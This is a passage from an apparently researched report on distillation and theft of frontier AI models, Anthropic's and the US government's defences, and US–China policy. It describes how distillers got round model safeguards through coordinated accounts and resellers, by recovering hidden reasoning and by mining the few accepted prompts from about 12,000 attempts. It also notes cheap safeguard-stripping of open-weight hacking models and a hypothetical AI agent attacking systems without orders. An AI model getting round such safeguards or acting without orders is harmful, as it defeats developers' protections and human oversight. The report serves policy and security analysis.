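The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's claim that training one of its models cost $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's own bill for that data may have been small. The public price of Claude Fable 5's answers is $50 per million tokens, so a billion tokens cost $50,000. The American developers spent far more to build models that could write those answers. The $5.6 million figure may therefore be accurate for one expense but far below what it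 would cost to build an equally capable model without distillation.

Still, the companies' behaviour suggests that they gained something valuable. Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts soon after Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000. It also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure and study new model designs, a benefit that a count of training examples would not include.

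### Defences and their limits

Answers that are useful to customers are usually also useful for training a student model, so defenders try to identify distillers or give them less to learn from.

It is hard to identify a distiller from a single question, because a request to analyse data looks the same whoever sends it. Anthropic instead looks for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar questions from coordinated accounts. The American agencies also recommend watching for accounts that run day and night. Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity. It also tries to trace accounts to an organisation and ban them together, because banning them one at a time achieves little when a single reseller may control more than 20,000.

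These checks don't help once somebody else has collected the answers. SenseTime bought conversation transcripts from data vendors, according to Anthropic, and the people in those conversations may have been using Claude for ordinary work. MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. To catch this, a developer has to investigate the businesses between itself and its users.

To make its answers less useful for training, Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Customers can still follow the argument, but a model trained on the summary misses many of the steps. Moonshot and DeepSeek nevertheless recovered some of the full reasoning. In another case, a company tested more than 12,000 requests. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic has since stopped new accounts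 from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the reasoning.

Safeguards against hacking can also protect against distillation. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. A strong defence at one company may therefore send distillers to other developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, according to Music Business Worldwide, though Anthropic believes antitrust rules make this harder.

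The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web warns that innocent customers could get worse answers and never find out. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95 per cent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. About 91 per cent of flagged accounts would then belong to ordinary customers. Looking at groups of accounts should reduce these errors. However, distillers check the quality of the answers for signs of tampering, according to gHale (2026), in *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*.

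### What a distiller needs

RAND's comparison between criminals and intelligence services largely doesn't apply to distillation. Even a developer with SL5 defences could have some of its models' abilities copied this way if it sold access to them. The companies that did the copying needed money, accounts and the capacity to train models, and would have gained little from a stock of zero-days.

The evidence also doesn't suggest that Chinese intelligence ran the campaigns. The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed them. Some of the customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude came from a user who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. These requests contained surveillance data about one person, including video from cameras outside military facilities.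 An intelligence service in charge of the operation is unlikely to have let Moonshot send this data to an American company.

Ordinary criminals take part mainly as suppliers, by stealing the payment cards and API keys that resellers use. A crime group could probably afford to distil on a small scale. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, a million answers at Fable's public price cost about $50,000, well within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for an OC3 group. A campaign the size of Alibaba's would cost about $7.5 million at that price, although Alibaba used other models and may have paid much less. The crime group would also need people who can train models, and if it wanted to copy hacking skills, it would have to get past the safeguards that stopped Zhipu.

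It would be easier for the group to wait for a company to do the work. Zhipu sought hacking skills shortly before it released GLM 5.3, and it has published the weights of earlier GLM models. If a company puts skills like these into an open-weight model, a criminal can get them by downloading the model.

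## How US–China competition changes the threat

The rivalry between the US and Chinese governments gives Chinese developers a reason to want American secrets and American developers a reason not to spend time guarding them. It also affects what criminals can download, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models.

### What a stolen model would be worth

US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. By May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it could get a licence to sell there.

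A Chinese developer that stole a set of weights would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the owner's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies. Stolen insights would let it do more with the chips it has. For example, a training method that halves the computing needed for a given result is as useful as doubling the number of chips. By making chips scarce, export controls may make theft more tempting, especially the theft of insights, even while they limit what a thief can do with stolen weights.

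The value of stolen weights also depends on how far behind the thief is. Suppose a Chinese developer would need eight months to build an equally good model itself, but only two months to get a stolen one working on its own equipment. The theft saves it about six months. If it were only three months behind, the theft would save one month, which may not be worth the risk of sanctions.

Dario Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the gap is much smaller. The Cipher Brief quotes him as saying that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic. But that comparison covers only models on sale, and a thief would want a developer's best model. Nobody can distil a model without access to its answers, so stealing the weights may be the only shortcut to a withheld model like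 Mythos. Withholding a model because it is dangerous therefore also makes it more valuable to steal.

These calculations assume that the thief gains only a better product. If the stolen model could do much of the work of AI research, it would also speed up the thief's later progress, and the theft could save far more time than the original lag.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published with a security forecast in April 2025, centres on a theft of this kind. The fictional American company OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival DeepCent by about six months, partly because China has only about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. OpenBrain keeps its Agent-2 model for its own research, but China steals the weights in February 2027. OpenBrain's security had been at SL2 in early 2026, and the company was working towards SL3 but was unlikely to stop a state.

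Some of these assumptions have held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at or just below SL3 in December 2026, and both restrict their strongest models to vetted customers. Amodei's estimate of the gap starts at the same point as the scenario's.

The scenario has been less accurate about China. In it, about half of the country's AI computing power was working for a single group led by DeepCent by mid-2026. In reality, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were still competing with one another and publishing weights. The scenario also depends on a single theft, whereas the copying documented so far has been distillation through thousands of accounts. The date of the fictional theft hasn't arrived yet, so the lack of a confirmed real one doesn't count against the forecast.

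### Models that nobody can withdraw

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report written with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, running on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran that model privately, no company could have cut off access to it by closing the attacker's account.

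The two committees also relay a warning from an unnamed American frontier developer, which reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The committees say anyone can strip its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, which is within the $10,000 budget RAND assigns to an OC2 attacker.

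The committees conclude from this that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months isn't much less than six, and it is within the lag that Britain's AI Security Institute measured. More importantly, an open model has caught up, at least on exploits, with a model whose developer withheld it. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months to use it before criminals could get something similar. But the comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu's, and building an exploit is only one part of an intrusion.

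Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even one success in ten could be enough for a criminal whose failures go unnoticed. The network was weakly defended, so the result is more worrying for an ordinary company than for a frontier developer.

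Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish such models, and their government encourages it. The committees quote an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and say that state investment and subsidised computing help the companies bear heavy losses. The low prices have attracted American businesses. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor, have used Chinese models for work such as customer assistance and programming.

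The US government could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but neither government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Competition may also lead to more of these models. The committees want the United States to build its own open-weight alternative, which would reduce American companies' dependence on China but give criminals another model to choose from. But Chinese officials have reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which might leave ordinary attackers with older ones.

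### Hackers who work for companies

RAND's scale separates ordinary attackers from states, but much of the hacking that the US government attributes to China involves private companies. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US, UK Sanction Chinese Company, People for Cyberattacks* (2024), the US Treasury uses the name APT31 for a group of intelligence officers, contract hackers and support staff who work for Hubei province's state security department. The group includes a Wuhan technology company.

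The US Treasury has sanctioned Shanghai Heiying, a security company that it says employed numerous hackers backed by China. It has also sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, for its part in intrusions attributed to the state-sponsored group Flax Typhoon (US Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group*). These are American accusations, and China denies that it supports hacking.

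A contractor of this kind is hard to place on RAND's scale. It may have no more staff and money than an OC3 crime group, but the government can give it targets and protect it from arrest. AI tools could supply much of the extra labour it needs for an OC4 operation. The Changsha group, which included two undergraduates and had links to security companies, may have fallen between these two levels. Developers therefore can't assume that every small team is a criminal group that will give up when an attack stops being profitable.

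A thief can also start without state backing and find a state buyer later. In February 2026, the US State Department sanctioned a Russian national, Sergey Zelenyuk, and his company, which trades as Operation Zero, in connection with trade secrets stolen from an American firm. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes this as the first use of a law against the theft of American intellectual property. A crime group with a broker doesn't need to know a foreign developer or intelligence officer who would buy a stolen training method.

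States can also approach a company through its business partners. In October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. Huang later acknowledged an affair. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the spying claims "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets were compromised. If the officials are right, the case is an example of access that AI tools don't provide.

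### Security against speed

Competition makes developers reluctant to accept security measures that slow their research. They are more willing to accept measures that cost only money. AI companies are recruiting people from American intelligence, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to a Financial Times account relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). These recruits can help a developer recognise a foreign service's methods. But if they recommend working in pairs on an isolated network, the company has to decide whether to accept the delay.

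A narrow lead makes it harder for an American developer to decide whether to spend time on security. A developer three months ahead of its Chinese rivals has less to lose from a theft than one twelve months ahead, but it is also less able to spare six weeks to prevent it. A narrow lead therefore reduces both the thief's reward and the developer's willingness to defend itself, so it doesn't clearly make theft less likely.

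Governments face a similar choice. When Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the rivalry. In MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, he argues that every month without theft is a month to build safeguards. His argument holds only if developers use the extra time to build them.

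### What the two governments have done

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to punish those responsible. He also disputed that Chinese models were open, writing that there was "nothing open" about models derived from malicious exploitation, according to The Decoder. The memo was a non-binding policy statement and imposed no sanctions (The Next Web, 2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

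Congress had already started on a stronger measure. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who had extracted capabilities from American models, and would create a public list of them. The government could then choose to freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) defends this discretion, arguing that a sanction the president can withhold gives the companies a reason to stop. Industry groups have raised concerns about the burden on cloud providers, who would have to check whether customers have ties to a listed company.

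Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI model makers in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He has also threatened to put companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. He limited these threats to covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", according to CNN. A day after the first threat, a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Kratsios meanwhile said that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration was trying to punish covert copying without restricting the open models that American companies use.

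China's response to the sanctions threat appeared on 27 July in China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September, China's foreign ministry answered the American agencies' joint advisory by telling Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", but it also called for more cooperation on AI, according to CNN. Later that month, the two presidents agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

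It's unclear whether the channel would cover theft. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident. A government is unlikely to report its own spies, so the channel seems more useful for accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's systems without orders. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian account of the meeting.

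Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, sent letters to five companies on 30 September. As a member of the minority party, he couldn't compel them to answer. But Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so from January they will control the committees that can issue subpoenas.

As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhipu was already on the list. On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. They included Zhisuan, which Ding founded, and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified measures, according to ETV Bharat's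 *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026).

The State Department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, the theft of trade secrets. That is easier to support than economic espionage, which the judge had found unproven. The Justice Department is appealing his decision. When it is hard to tell whether thieves are working for a state, penalizing those who benefited may be more practical than trying to establish who gave the orders.

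The government's broadest action came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies the computing power of more than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that data centres already offering this service have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain approval. Beijing again threatened to respond.

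Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks the Nvidia scandal prompted the rule. The scandal also strengthened support in Congress for further controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package. The bills would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and help the government track where exported chips go. The package still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

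Most of these measures are meant to punish copying or deny China computing power, and none requires an American developer to reach a particular security level. On 22 October, Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, under which NIST and the industry would write voluntary standards against distillation. Developers can still largely choose how much to spend on securing their model weights.

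### How much of China's progress is its own

The two House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. On this view, theft threatens the American lead, and the government should help developers prevent it. The Cipher Brief's commentary goes further, describing theft as a national strategy that the Chinese leadership directs. It argues that data from earlier breaches, such as the 2015 theft of security-clearance files on more than 20 million US federal employees, can show which people inside a company are in debt or vulnerable to pressure.

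That is a plausible way to recruit an insider, but the commentary gives no example of China using the data against an AI developer. It ends by recommending a secure communications product that its authors are building. It also cites Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which the judge later threw out.

China's commerce ministry attributes the country's progress to long-term research, investment and open cooperation, and says it has "nothing to do" with stolen trade secrets. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai calls the Kratsios memo an escalation of American technology controls and says it reflects unease about China's open-source models. The ministry's claim is too broad, given how much copying Anthropic has documented. The committees' claim also goes further than the public evidence. Just Security's commentary, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public record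 doesn't show how much any particular Chinese developer relies on distillation. Huizenga's bill would require the government to investigate that question. The findings could do more to settle the dispute than another count of fraudulent accounts.

Another objection is that the theft argument helps the American companies that make it. The committees found that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. If sanctions made those models harder to use, OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition on price. Woodward and Rogoyski note that developers who need enormous investment also have a reason to publicise how dangerous their models are. Johnson (*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026) adds that ownership of the data in AI systems is disputed.

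American developers' warnings can be self-serving and still correct. The objection that they are self-serving is more persuasive against restrictions on open models than against better security for weights. Better security would take the developers time and money and wouldn't directly harm their competitors. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some people also caution against broad anti-China measures. Suspicion of everyone with family in China could drive away good researchers without stopping an outside contractor who finds a security flaw.

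Others think that treating AI as a race is the greater danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to give up some safety to go faster. Greater hostility between teams can make a disaster more likely. Knowing more about each other's progress can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. Spying would supply that information. The model is very simple, but it suggests that even a theft that gives a rival no new capability could make both sides less careful.

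People who favour strong security can accept much of this. A developer whose secrets are safe can slow down without handing its work to a rival, and a rival that can't see its progress has less reason to panic. They disagree with critics of the race mostly about what developers would do with the lead that security protects. If developers used it only to go faster, better security would make little difference to the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe.

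### American spying on Chinese developers

Little is publicly known about American spying on Chinese AI developers. Documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had broken into the networks of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in 2014. In October 2025, China accused the NSA of attacking its National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. Neither case involved the theft of an AI model, and there is no publicly confirmed case of American intelligence stealing from a Chinese AI developer.

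American agencies may have less reason to steal weights, because they can download many of the best Chinese models. They would still want to know about unreleased models, training methods and military uses. The lack of public cases is weak evidence about whether either country has stolen from the other.
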